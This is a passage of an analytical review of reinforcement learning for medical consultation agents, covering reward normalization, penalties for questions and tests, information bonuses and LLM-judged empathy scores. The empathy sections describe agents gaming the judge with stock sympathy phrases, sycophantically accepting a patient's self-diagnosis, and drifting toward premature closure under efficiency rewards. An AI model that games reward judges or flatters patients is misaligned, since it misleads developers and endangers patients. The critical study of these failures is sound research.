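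However, the base model made only 0.69 unsupported claims per answer, so both kinds of training made this problem worse. Counting claims also favours longer answers, and Gu and colleagues report that GRPO shortened its answers more than CRPO did. The reward does not check whether the reasoning is true, so a conclusion that refers back to an invented finding still earns the extra half point. The gains therefore show that the added reward terms changed how the model reasons, but they are weak evidence that its reasoning became more faithful.

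### Tests in clinical dialogue

Gu and colleagues tested CRPO only on single-turn, multiple-choice questions. GDPO has been tested in settings closer to a real consultation, mainly in Song and colleagues' work on dementia care. They trained the same nine-billion-parameter model with GDPO and with GRPO, using the same data, simulator and computing budget. The GDPO model scored 0.74 for quality of care and the GRPO model scored 0.67. Serious safety violations occurred in 7.6% of the GDPO model's dialogues and 11.5% of the GRPO model's.

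The language model that scored the dialogues came from a different family than the training judge, which makes the result more credible. But the test had only 200 scenarios, so if each was played once, the difference in safety comes to about eight dialogues. The task also involves calming and guiding a patient, but not making a diagnosis.

Song and colleagues improved on GDPO by ranking the rollouts on each reward instead of dividing by the standard deviation, which raised quality of care to 0.77. They credit ranking with protecting tied rollouts when one outlier shifts the group's mean, but their formula does not quite do that. If three rollouts tie at 0 and a fourth scores 1, and the tied rollouts share their average rank, the formula gives −0.33 for each tied rollout and +1 for the fourth, the same proportions as the −0.58 and +1.73 from standard normalization. The gain probably comes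 from something else, such as the limit that ranking puts on extreme scores.

*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) uses both algorithms to train an agent that looks up facts in a patient's record and then recommends a first treatment. A judge gives the agent 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and explaining the choice. Chen and colleagues adopted GDPO because GRPO cannot distinguish between two attempts with the same total score, even if one gathers information well but chooses the wrong treatment and the other gathers it poorly but chooses the right one. Their eight-billion-parameter model, trained with GDPO, scored 18.8% higher than GPT-5.2 on this reward. The agent only queries records, so the result is weak evidence about training agents to talk to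 patients.

Murphy and Saenz tried a related idea in simplified clinical tasks, using separate training updates for gathering information and for acting on it. The average value of the agent's decisions in high-risk cases rose from 0.157 to 0.248 at the best point in training, which they selected using the test cases. By the end of training it had fallen back to 0.158, and the agent was asking more questions than before.

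Developers of agents that question patients have kept to the standard method of normalizing the total reward, as in ResidencyRL and the consultation training in *MedDDC-Eval* (2026). It is hard to predict how GDPO would handle ResidencyRL's six dimensions, because most of the rewards in Liu and colleagues' experiments came from simple automatic checks, while a language model assigns nearly all of ResidencyRL's scores. Normalizing each dimension separately would magnify inconsistencies in the model's scoring along with meaningful differences.

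### Who should set the weights

Developers usually set the weights themselves. Lai and colleagues adjusted theirs after reading high-scoring dialogues, which at least let them see what the agent was sacrificing to score well. Clinicians more often help define good care than set the weights. In Chen and colleagues' study, the standard comes from oncologists' documented treatment decisions, but the reward counts the three scores equally. The physicians in Qiu and colleagues' study did assign weights to the criteria they wrote for each case, but those weights were used to evaluate the agent rather than train it.

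Clinicians are well placed to judge how much harm a missed red flag can do. ResidencyRL gives communication a ninth of its primary score, and patients may think a clear explanation or a considerate manner deserves more. Neither group could easily say whether communication should be worth 0.33 or 0.5, but both could compare pairs of consultations, such as a brisk one and a longer, kinder one that reach the same plan. Researchers could then estimate weights from their choices. If people refused to accept a missed emergency in exchange for any improvement elsewhere, that would support treating a missed emergency as a veto.

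Developers would still need to check what the agent gives up after training with those weights, because GRPO does not apply them directly.

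## What a reward for efficiency does to questioning and safety

Unlike accuracy and empathy, efficiency can be taken too far. Needless questions tire a sick person, and needless tests cost money and can do harm. But an agent that hurries may never ask for a fact that would change the plan. Liévin and colleagues cite research that found that premature closure is the most common source of diagnostic error in clinical practice, and they say it is just as prevalent in AI systems. Penalizing the agent for each question discourages needless ones, but it may also teach the agent to stop too early.

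### Why developers charge for questions and tests

Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, point out that rewarding only the final diagnosis does not discourage redundant or expensive tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) indicates how much spending is avoidable. In its tests, GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of cases correctly at a cost of $2,745 per case, while o3 reached 78.6% at $7,850. MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates existing models, reached 79.9% at $2,397, less than a third of o3's cost.

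Peng and colleagues build the cost into training. They score a diagnostic workup as

U = correct − a × (number of tests) − b × (total price) − c × (requests for unavailable tests),

where "correct" is 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and a, b and c set the charges. When the agent hesitates between actions, the method plays out short continuations from each one. The agent's choice then earns its average U minus the average for all the actions it was considering.

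An agent may be uncertain whether to order an ECG or a CT scan for a patient with chest pain. If continuations from either test reach the right diagnosis three times in four, but the penalties average 0.05 after the ECG and 0.20 after the CT, the scores are 0.70 and 0.55. Measured from the average of the two scores, ordering the ECG earns +0.075 and ordering the CT earns −0.075. Peng and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy while reducing the number and cost of tests, so such a penalty does not have to make an agent less accurate.

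However, their formula gives every correct diagnosis a value of 1, so the agent is penalized no more for missing a heart attack than for missing a pulled muscle. If heart attacks are rare, average accuracy can rise while the agent gets worse at recognizing them.

### How a small charge shortens consultations

Murphy and Saenz looked for this problem in three synthetic tasks for which they could calculate the best possible policy. The agent, a small medical model called MedGemma-4B, reviews medication refill requests, works up chest or abdominal pain, or chooses how strongly to treat a patient at risk of both clots and bleeding. It requests one finding at a time, and a simulator reports whether the finding is present.

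In one refill case, a patient taking an ACE inhibitor, such as lisinopril, has no recent lab results. The best policy asks three questions about kidney function and dehydration, then adjusts the dose. It receives a reward of 0.81 after a penalty of 0.03 per question.

Each question reduces the reward far less than a serious mistake does. In one abdominal emergency, the best policy obtains four findings before starting emergency treatment and receives a reward of 0.83. An agent trained only on this reward most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17. Asking three more questions would have lowered its reward by 0.09, but taking the right action would have raised it by 0.75.

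The agent fails to learn this partly because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward between rollouts. In an invented example, four rollouts of an ordinary case all choose the same correct action, after one, two, three and four questions. The shortest gets an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34, and cutting the penalty per question to 0.001 would not change this. Whenever the rollouts agree on the action, their rewards differ only by the number of questions, and training strongly favours asking fewer.

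Because ordinary cases like this are more common than emergencies, training often and consistently teaches the agent to be brief, but only occasionally teaches it when brevity is dangerous.

### A better average and worse emergencies

The chest and abdominal pain task offers 18 possible findings and five final actions. Murphy and Saenz designed it so that emergency treatment needs several supporting findings, while an intermediate action does reasonably well in common cases. The task is a stress test for a known weakness, and its failure rates are weak evidence of how often a clinical agent would fail.

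Each agent attempted each of 60 new cases 12 times. The results for the outcome reward and for the information credit, a bonus for informative questions, are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The other results each come from a single training run.

| Training | Overall value | Questions | Value before question costs | High-risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.251 | 2.5 | 0.326 | 0.160 |
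| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 0.340 | 0.098 |
| Outcome reward and information credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 0.375 | 0.157 |
| Separate updates for asking and acting, at the end of training | 0.304 | 5.0 | 0.454 | 0.158 |

The fourth column measures the quality of the final actions by adding 0.03 per question back to the overall value. With the outcome reward alone, overall value rose by 0.034, of which about 0.020 came from asking fewer questions and about 0.014 from better final actions. The best policy asks about 3.9 questions. The base model already asked fewer than that, and training reduced the number further.

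The fall in high-risk value is the most worrying result and also the least certain, because only two of the 60 cases are high-risk. Murphy and Saenz also count the share of cases in which at least one of the 12 attempts comes within 0.03 of the best policy's reward, which they call support. The base model manages this for one of the two emergencies. One of the three outcome-only runs lost that case, and the other two kept it, for an average of 0.33. (The paper's text prints 0.038, but its table of results has 0.33.)

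The evidence from the 35 moderate cases is firmer. Support in these cases was 0.26 for the base model, 0.38 after outcome-only training and 0.67 with the information credit. The credit seems to have helped, although the ranges for overall value overlap across the training runs. In emergencies, the credit only restored the base model's performance.

Separate updates for asking and acting produced the best decisions in the table, but the extra questions offset most of the gain. The separate updates also made the agent bad at judging when to stop asking. At the checkpoint that did best on emergencies, support in benign cases had fallen from 0.48 to 0.04 because the agent kept investigating patients who needed no further questions.

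### Paying for informative questions

The information credit rewards a fall in entropy, Murphy and Saenz's measure of uncertainty about the patient's condition:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible conditions. Entropy is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit, the uncertainty of an even choice, is 0.69 nats.

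If Wendi's swelling is equally likely to be an allergy or a drug reaction, and an answer moves the odds to 88% against 12%, entropy falls from 0.69 to about 0.37. The answer has removed roughly 0.33 nats. The training reward becomes

R = U − 0.03 × (number of questions) + λ × (total fall in entropy),

where U is again the value of the final action and λ, the coefficient, sets the size of the bonus. Murphy and Saenz use the bonus only in training and test every agent on the original reward, so an agent can't improve its test score just by collecting bonuses.

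Despite its name, credit-assignment GRPO rewards the dialogue as a whole rather than crediting each question separately. The reward includes the total fall in entropy, which equals the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so a useless question is still rewarded for the useful ones around it.

The formula also fails to reward questions that uncover an emergency, which are the cases that matter most. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of an emergency, which is an entropy of 0.20 nats. An alarming answer raises the chance to 40%, and entropy rises to 0.67. As printed, the formula gives this question a credit of −0.47 nats, although it was the best question the agent could have asked. If further answers raise the chance to 95%, the total credit for the questions is zero, because the agent is exactly as certain as when it started. Any reward for discovering the emergency has to come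 from the final action.

This may help explain why the credit did so little for high-risk patients, whom the agents still asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that how much a question lowers entropy is different from how much it helps the decision. They suggest rewarding questions by how likely they are to change the best action.

Other developers have tried different measures. *ProMed* (2025) counts the new facts that a question brings out and weights them by clinical importance, so a question that reveals an alarming symptom can earn credit even if the answer makes the diagnosis less certain. *PCQC* (2026) addresses the problem of crediting whole dialogues by sampling several questions from the same point in a consultation, comparing them, and crediting each question's words separately. One of the questions then continues the consultation, and a separate reward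 scores the final diagnosis.

### The right bonus depends on the task

A bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the charge. Murphy and Saenz estimate that a useful question in the anticoagulation task removes about 0.33 nats, so the bonus covers the 0.03 charge only if

λ × 0.33 > 0.03, or λ > 0.09.

With a coefficient of 0.03, a useful question earns 0.01 and costs 0.03. With 0.1 it gains the agent 0.003 after the charge, and with 0.2 it gains 0.036, even if the answer cannot change the treatment. The agents behaved much as this arithmetic predicts:

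| Coefficient | Questions | Dialogues with one question | Overall value | Value before question costs | Value at high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.061 | 0.396 |
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.030 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.027 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.044 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.032 | 0.446 |

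The best policy averages about 2.8 questions per dialogue, so a coefficient of 0.03 led to too few and 0.2 to too many. Murphy and Saenz regard 0.1 as the best calibrated because its average, 2.67, is close to the best policy's. But 62% of those dialogues contained a single question, so the rest must have averaged more than five, with only six findings to ask about. The agent therefore mostly asked too few questions or too many, even though its average was about right.

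The two versions that asked the fewest questions had slightly higher overall values than the base model, but only because their question costs were lower. Before those costs were subtracted, every trained version's decisions were worth less than the base model's. Small differences may be due to chance, because each version was trained only once and even the best policy is worth only 0.075 more than always choosing the best fixed action.

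The last column shows that a separate score for dangerous cases can also mislead. The agent that asked the fewest questions did best for patients at high risk of a clot, so a developer who looked only at those patients would have chosen it. Murphy and Saenz found that this outcome-only agent succeeded with these patients by treating aggressively on little information, which suits those likely to clot but endangers those likely to bleed.

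A developer also cannot reuse a coefficient from one task in another. A coefficient of 0.2 led to too many questions here, but in the chest and abdominal pain task the agent trained with it asked about half as many as the best policy.

### How reinforcement learning can erode careful habits

Most developers train a model on examples before reinforcement learning, which might protect it from learning bad shortcuts. Murphy and Saenz tested this in the refill task by first training the agent on demonstrations of a careful protocol.

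| Training | Overall value | High-risk value | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Supervised training | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Same, then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Same, then outcome reward and information credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Supervised training made the agent more careful with high-risk patients, but reinforcement learning then pushed high-risk value well below the base model's, even though the overall score became the best in the experiment. The information credit delayed this decline but did not prevent it; high-risk value was still 0.205 at an early checkpoint.

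Murphy and Saenz attribute the higher overall value to asking fewer questions. But asking fewer questions directly accounts for only 0.045 of the 0.113 gain, so most of the gain must have come from different final actions, presumably in lower-risk cases.

Seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk. Based on the published averages, value in the other 53 rose from about 0.33 to 0.48, so the overall average rose despite the loss in the high-risk cases. Each high-risk case would have needed about seven times the weight of each other case to cancel the overall gain.

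Multiplying the rewards in high-risk cases by seven would not correct the training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each case, which cancels the multiplication. A developer could instead show the agent such cases more often, increase their weight after the division, or make the penalty for the dangerous error large relative to the other reward differences within the same case. ResidencyRL takes the last approach in its adversarial cases, where the penalty for missing a red flag is far larger than the penalty for a long conversation. Liévin and colleagues report that training reduced the rate of missed red flags by 31%, but they did not test the length penalty separately.

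Murphy and Saenz also tested whether reinforcement learning could fill a gap in the demonstrations. When they removed all the high-risk examples from the supervised training for the chest and abdominal pain task, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no such choices to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the examples, the agent chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts but still did badly in a typical emergency.

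They then trained this second agent further with the information credit and tested it on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. High-risk value rose from −0.285 to 0.092, but support in those cases fell from 1.00 to 0.14. Murphy and Saenz conclude that the training did not repair the gap. That judgement is a little harsh, because a patient gets one consultation, not the best of twelve, and the average high-risk consultation improved. But 0.092 is still poor, and overall value fell from 0.337 to 0.236.

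These results show that training can produce a careless agent even when the best policy under the reward is to question carefully. They don't show that a penalty of 0.03 would harm real patients, because they all come from one small model, short training runs and invented values for each action that no clinicians have checked.

### No charge and no bonus

In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make the reward for a correct diagnosis depend on the evidence behind it, with no separate reward or penalty for asking questions. Their eight-billion-parameter agent, which can read images, works through cases from published reports of rare diseases. It interviews the patient, performs examinations, orders tests, consults specialists and searches the medical literature, usually making 20 to 30 decisions per case.

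The reward for a diagnosis is

R = correctness × (0.10 + 0.90 × √coverage),

where coverage is the share of the case's image records, such as scans and pathology slides, for which the agent has obtained a specialist's report. If a case has four such records, a correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with one, 0.74 with two, 0.88 with three and 1.00 with all four.

A wrong diagnosis scores zero, however many reports the agent collects, or −0.05 if the agent attempted no workup. The agent therefore can't earn reward just by gathering evidence, whereas Feng and colleagues give it a point for every answered question. But it still earns more by requesting reports it doesn't need. If the first scan settles the diagnosis, reading the other three nearly doubles the reward, and no term penalizes the extra requests.

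The reward arrives only at the end, so Zhan and colleagues share out the credit with GiGPO's step-by-step advantages, which here compare decisions made at similar stages of different rollouts. The score for a step is

step score = 0.99^(steps remaining) × R − 0.01 if the action breaks the required format.

An action 20 steps before the end receives about 82% of the final reward. This mildly penalizes length, because each further step reduces the credit for all earlier actions by 1%. Unlike a flat penalty on length, it takes nothing from a consultation that earns zero, so a quick wrong diagnosis scores no better than a slow one. The format penalty applies only to the action that breaks the format.

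A budget limits the length more firmly. At first, the agent has at most four questions, ten workup turns and one literature search. The limits rise in three steps to ten questions, 20 workup turns and three searches. DoctorAgent-RL also used turn budgets, but drew them at random. Asking another question within the budget does not lower the reward, so the agent has no direct reason to ask fewer.

On 2,500 test cases, the results were these, in percentages except for the turns:

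| Model | Correct diagnosis | Correct, with at least half the test findings | Test findings obtained | Workup turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.3 | 6.6 | 30.8 | 5.6 |
| Supervised training | 24.7 | 18.8 | 57.1 | 10.2 |
| Same, then GRPO | 34.5 | 30.8 | 73.9 | 18.3 |
| Same, then GiGPO | 37.1 | 32.5 | 73.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9 | 25.7 | 53.5 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 62.8 | 12.8 |

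Reinforcement learning after supervised training made this agent investigate more, whereas the opposite happened in the refill task. The agent also became much more accurate, and few of its correct diagnoses were based on too little evidence. Two senior physicians reviewed 200 consultations with accepted diagnoses and gave 83% of them a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for relying on findings the agent had received.

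The agent did not become efficient, though. It used nearly all of its 20 workup turns, while GPT-5 made far more correct diagnoses with five fewer turns. Compared with supervised training alone, GiGPO added 7.6 workup turns per case but only 0.8 actions that revealed anything new. Some of the new actions may have replaced questions to the patient, but much of the extra work was probably redundant.

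The reward also does little to guide how much history the agent takes, because coverage counts only reports on images. Late in training, the average number of questions ranged from 2.6 to 8.4 among versions that used the same diagnosis reward but differed in how they selected cases or assigned credit.

Zhan and colleagues did not train a version without the coverage term, so they cannot say how much it contributed. Increasing the budget gradually seems to have made little difference to accuracy. Without adaptive selection of training cases, the agent correctly diagnosed 40.9% of the solvable cases with growing budgets and 40.0% with the full budget from the start. The smaller budgets saved computation by making early training consultations 45.5% shorter.

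Zhan and colleagues also don't report dangerous conditions separately, so a rise in average accuracy could hide missed emergencies here too. They do report one safety skill that got worse. The simulator sometimes returns the wrong image, and the agent should notice before using it. After supervised training, the agent caught 92.2% of images from the wrong kind of scan and 73.3% of those showing the wrong body part. After GiGPO, these rates fell to 82.2% and 52.6%.

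Zhan and colleagues suggest that the training examples did not teach the agent to tell the two kinds of error apart. They also warn that the agents did not all encounter the same faulty images, which makes the comparison less exact. Still, even with no penalty for asking questions, the agent lost part of a safety skill while its average accuracy rose.

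## Whether an empathy score measures empathy

Training can raise the empathy score an LLM judge gives a conversation, but that score may measure something narrower than what patients and doctors mean by empathy.

### Wording, feeling understood, and what follows

Suppose the agent tells Wendi, "That must be frightening, and I want to make sure you're safe." Anyone who reads the transcript can recognize this as empathic wording, but only Wendi could say whether she feels understood. The message may also affect whether she mentions something she would otherwise have kept to herself, trusts the advice, or stops taking her pills and goes to the emergency department.

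These things often go together, but not always. Wendi may find the sentence hollow if she has already read it twice. She may feel understood by a brisk doctor who asks for the pill's name and sees the problem, or by an agent that agrees with her when she is wrong.

In Doctor-R1 and ResidencyRL, a judge scores empathy by reading the conversation, and no patient reports how it felt, so the scores depend on the wording. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their training relies on proxy metrics rather than patient outcomes.

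Disclosure affects ResidencyRL's reward indirectly, since an agent that misses a hidden fact is likely to lose marks for diagnosis and management. But the agent rarely needs to be kind to uncover the fact. Wendi, for example, names her pill when asked directly, whether the agent is warm or cold. Only the most difficult adversarial patients require persistent, empathetic probing before they admit the truth. An agent can learn from them that patience and tact help, but the developers wrote that rule into the simulator's instructions, so it isn't evidence that real patients would disclose more to an empathetic agent.

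Wording is still reasonable to score, because an agent in a text chat has no face or voice and must show concern almost entirely through its words. But it is hard to distinguish considerate words that fit this patient from considerate words that would fit anyone.

### What the judges look for

The judges for Doctor-R1, MAQuE and ResidencyRL look for different things:

| Measure | Scale | What it covers |
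|---|---|---|
| Doctor-R1, "empathy and clarity" | −5 to +5 | Simple, reassuring and compassionate language |
| MAQuE, empathy | 1 to 5 | Care, respect and emotional awareness |
| ResidencyRL, fostering the relationship | 1 to 5 | Rapport, openness and respect for the patient's autonomy |
| ResidencyRL, gathering information | 1 to 5 | Open-ended questions and active listening |
| ResidencyRL, responding to emotions | 1 to 5 | Validating and supporting the patient's emotions |

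Doctor-R1's item combines two qualities, so an agent can raise its score by dropping medical jargon without becoming more compassionate. The judge's instructions describe only the two ends of the scale. The lowest score is for language that is robotic, full of jargon and likely to make the patient more anxious. Read literally, this description counts against honest bad news, because a man who has coughed up half a litre of blood should become more anxious when he learns that his life is in danger.

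Liévin and colleagues give their judge a more useful description of the middle of the scale. An agent scores 5 for communication if it connects with the patient naturally and with deep empathy, exploring their emotions unprompted. It scores 3 if it is professional but formulaic, with generic empathy and little that is specific to the patient, and 1 if it is cold or dismissive. A judge that applies these descriptions well should give stock phrases a middling score at best.

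The three ResidencyRL scales count equally, so a third of the communication score depends on how the agent gathers information, which is only loosely related to empathy. Liévin and colleagues say the communication score also covers shared decision-making, but none of the three scales is devoted to it. An agent would have trouble sharing decisions with the patient, because it loses points for telling the patient the plan intended for the clinician.

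MAQuE's judge can give high marks before the agent has learned much about the patient. Lai and colleagues report how the empathy scores changed as the consultations went on, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Turns | Doctor-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Doctor-R1 scored higher on empathy after one turn than GPT-4.1 did after ten. An agent has little chance to notice how a patient feels in one turn, so Doctor-R1's early score probably reflects sympathetic phrasing more than emotional awareness. All three models also scored higher in longer consultations, so a difference in empathy scores between a brief agent and a talkative one may partly reflect length.

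### Do people agree with the judges?

The published check of Doctor-R1's training judge does not cover empathy. Lai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and two physicians score 40 cases, and compared their rankings with those of the Qwen3-8B judge that supplied the reward. The rank correlation was about 0.52 with GPT-4.1 and only about 0.24 with the physicians. The judge ranked GPT-5 first of the four models tested, while the physicians ranked it third. Their detailed scores cover safety, medical accuracy, information gathering and completeness, so even a strong correlation would have been little evidence that the judge recognizes empathy.

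The direct human evidence comes from the five annotators without medical training, who read pairs of dialogues and chose the agent whose tone better conveyed care, respect and support. They preferred Doctor-R1, which also had the highest MAQuE empathy score. This suggests that ordinary readers notice the same warmth as an LLM judge. But the annotators were reading about someone else's illness and were asked about tone, so their answers are also evidence about wording. A patient might answer differently, particularly if frightened or in pain.

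Lai and colleagues rank the models by a win rate that ignores ties:

win rate = wins / (wins + losses).

Leaving ties out of the win rate is a fair way to rank models, but it can make a small difference look large. If two agents tie in 90 of 100 comparisons and one wins eight of the other ten, its win rate is 80%, even though readers usually saw no difference.

For ResidencyRL, Liévin and colleagues compared an LLM judge with board-certified physicians on 97 simulated cases. The judge scored each consultation against criteria written for that case, while the physicians gave an overall preference between the trained agent and the base model. The physicians preferred the trained agent in 85 cases, and in those the judge scored it a median of 0.61 points higher than the base model on a five-point scale. In the other 12 cases, where the physicians preferred the base model or had no preference,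 the judge still scored the trained agent a median of 0.31 points higher.

The judge's scores therefore reflected part of what the physicians valued, since the trained agent's lead was larger when the physicians preferred it. But the judge also scored that agent higher when they did not. Liévin and colleagues call this a positive bias and suggest that it arose because the agent was trained using similar automated scores. The size of the bias is uncertain because there were only 12 cases in which the physicians did not prefer the trained agent. The judge's scores were also averaged over three simulated runs of each case, so they did not cover exactly the same conversations that the physicians assessed.

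The judge's agreement with clinicians was tested on different criteria from those in the training reward, so Liévin and colleagues go too far in concluding that this agreement validates the judge's use as a training signal. The test criteria could include empathy, but the published comparison doesn't report each criterion separately, so it doesn't show how well the "responding to emotions" scale matches human opinion. The suggested cause of the bias still applies to that scale, because the agent was trained directly to score well on it.

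### ResidencyRL's two results on empathy

The training judge gave the agent higher scores on all three communication scales. It assessed the base model and the trained agent on 200 ordinary cases and 200 adversarial ones, none of which had appeared in training:

| Scale | Ordinary, base model | Ordinary, trained | Adversarial, base model | Adversarial, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 3.62 | 3.94 | 3.36 | 3.88 |
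| Fostering the relationship | 2.85 | 3.27 | 2.96 | 3.57 |
| Responding to emotions | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.74 | 3.57 |

The gains are too large to put down to chance. On ordinary cases, though, the trained agent scored 3.06 for responding to emotions, which is almost exactly the score for professional but generic empathy on the judge's scale. Before training, it scored somewhat below that level.

The gain was nearly twice as large on the adversarial cases, at 0.83 points against 0.43. The patients in these cases include people in a mental health crisis and victims of abuse, so an agent has more emotion to respond to. Some patients open up only to empathetic questioning, which may also have contributed, although adversarial cases were rare in training. Liévin and colleagues did not test either explanation.

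The judge used the same scoring method as the reward, so these results mainly confirm that the agent learned to satisfy the reward, as Liévin and colleagues point out. They treat evaluations on other cases as their main evidence. One is AMIE Mx, a test of care over three visits, where the score for patient communication rose from 83.7% to 92.2%. Its criteria differ from the training reward, but the judge is again Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any bias the model has toward a particular style could affect both scores.

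The physicians' comparisons do not depend on a language model's scoring. Without knowing which agent was which, the physicians preferred the trained agent's empathy and tone in 29 of the 97 cases (29.9%) and the base model's in 8 (8.2%). The other 60 (62%) were ties. The win rate that Lai and colleagues use, which leaves out ties, would be 78%, although the physicians saw no difference in most cases.

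It is tempting to read the ties as proof that the training judge exaggerated the improvement, but the two results are not directly comparable:

- The judge gave each consultation a score, while the physicians compared two consultations. If the score rose by one point in 43% of cases and stayed the same in the others, the average would rise by 0.43 and most pairs could still look equal.
- The physicians assessed "empathy and tone", which is broader than responding to emotions.
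- The judge's cases came from the same automated process as the training cases. Clinicians designed the physicians' cases.
- In the physicians' comparison, both agents worked within a system of prompts, tools and workflows that experts had tuned for the base model. That system may already have corrected some of the base model's coldness.

The physicians' result is the more convincing of the two, and it supports a modest improvement. The physicians also seem to have judged the trained agent's manner separately from its overall quality, since they preferred it overall in 87.6% of cases but for its empathy in fewer than a third. They preferred its information gathering far more often, in 90.7% of cases.

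Being that thorough can be inconsiderate, even when the agent writes kindly. Oncologists who reviewed 100 simulated cancer consultations found that the trained agent repeatedly asked several questions in one message. They warned that this could overwhelm patients, especially those coming to terms with a possible cancer diagnosis, and make their answers less complete.

### When the score rises without the empathy

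An empathy score is a measurable proxy for empathy, which is hard to measure directly. Early in training, the score and the agent's actual empathy may improve together, because a cold agent has many real improvements to make. Later, the agent may find ways to raise the score that don't help the patient. Liévin and colleagues call this over-optimization and cite a 2022 paper on it by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They consider clinical conversation more susceptible to the problem than mathematics or programming, where the reward can be based on a definite check.

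The simplest form is stock sympathy, which Lai and colleagues saw early in Doctor-R1's training. Even a low weight on empathy can encourage it. One extra point for empathy adds 0.5 / 31 = 0.016 to a turn's reward. Suppose four replies ask the same good question. Three earn 0.700, and the fourth, which begins with a sympathetic phrase, earns 0.716. Under standard GRPO, the fourth reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the judge consistently rewards the phrase, the agent learns to use it in every reply.

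A developer can partly guard against this by penalizing repetition. In Liévin and colleagues' tests on the clinicians' cases, an agent that says something like "Thank you for sharing" after every answer can score no more than 4 out of 5 for natural questioning. ResidencyRL's training reward also lowers the style score for repetitive phrases. These rules make an agent vary its expressions of sympathy, but they can't ensure that each one fits the patient.

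False reassurance is more dangerous. A message telling Wendi not to worry because she probably has a simple allergy would sound kind and might score well for simple, reassuring language. Doctor-R1's veto should catch this if the judge recognizes the medical error. An empty promise is harder to catch. In the dialogue that Lai and colleagues published, Doctor-R1 tells the man who coughed up blood to go to an emergency room, then promises to support him and guide his care after he arrives. The published evaluation praises the supportive language but doesn't address whether a chatbot could guide his care in a hospital.

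An agent can also please patients by agreeing with them. Wendi suspects an allergic reaction, so an agent that accepted her explanation might seem attentive while leaving her on the drug that caused the swelling. In a similar case published by Liévin and colleagues, a 43-year-old woman with ten months of abdominal symptoms has been to six hospitals and demands surgery to drain a fistula, an abnormal passage between organs. The base model says it is sorry that she has struggled to get care, then accepts her explanation. It never asks whether she might be pregnant, and it lists a fistula or abscess as a main diagnosis.

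The trained agent questions the contradictions in her account until she admits that she has no fistula, and keeps asking about pregnancy when she avoids the question. A physician who reviewed the case preferred the trained agent's list of possible diagnoses. The case shows why a judge should distinguish between acknowledging a patient's distress and accepting their self-diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it cannot show how often either model gives in to a patient.

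The communication scores of the agent trained in ResidencyRL show little sign that over-optimization had gone far. They were still rising when training stopped, and the scores for responding to emotions were well below the maximum. Doctor-R1 scored 93.8 out of 100 for empathy on MAQuE, which leaves little room to rate an excellent manner above a good one. Further training on a score that high would be more likely to reward responses that suit the judge's quirks.

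### Does training for warmth lower accuracy?

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained this way become not only less reliable but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

The instructions for making responses warmer require the rewritten response to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and sound like a message to a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail and adding little length. If the rewritten responses followed these instructions, they contained no new factual errors for the models to copy, so the warm manner itself must have made the models less reliable.

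One plausible explanation is that a model learns to validate too broadly. "It makes sense that you're frightened" is true whatever is causing Wendi's swelling. "It makes sense that you think it's an allergy" is also defensible, but a model that says this could easily go on to agree that it is an allergy. Training that rewards warmth without checking the facts may not teach the model to avoid doing so.

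Lai and colleagues report that Doctor-R1's empathy and accuracy rose together on MAQuE, which seems to suggest the opposite. ResidencyRL also improved on both. On the adversarial cases, the share of consultations with a good list of diagnoses that included the correct one rose from 81% to 88%, while the communication scores also increased.

These results show that an agent can become warmer and more accurate in the same course of training. Warmth may still have reduced accuracy, because both rewards also gave credit for correct diagnoses, and training could have raised accuracy by more than warmth lowered it. The warmth study is a better guide to the effect of warmth alone, because it changed how the models expressed themselves while trying to keep the content the same. However, its models were not learning to take a medical history, so its results don't establish how large the effect would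 be in a clinical agent.

The nearest clinical test compares Doctor-R1 with a version trained with no weight on empathy or humility. The full version scored 54.44 on HealthBench's emergency referral cases, and the version without those rewards scored 54.31. Lai and colleagues found a negative safety score in 0.8% of the full version's responses and 1.0% of the other version's. Rewarding empathy and humility therefore did not visibly reduce safety in this experiment. But the test changed both together, and humility could offset some of the harm that warmth might do, since a model that admits uncertainty is less likely to offer false reassurance. The published comparison also leaves out diagnostic accuracy.

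Comparisons between models also show no simple trade-off between empathy and accuracy. In Lai and colleagues' MAQuE results, GPT-5 was the most accurate at 67% but scored only 47.8 for empathy. Grok-4 scored 90.6 for empathy and 58% for accuracy, while UltraMedical-70B scored lower than Grok-4 on both, at 83.4 and 52%. A high empathy score therefore doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, but these models differ in too many ways for their scores to show how warmth affects accuracy.

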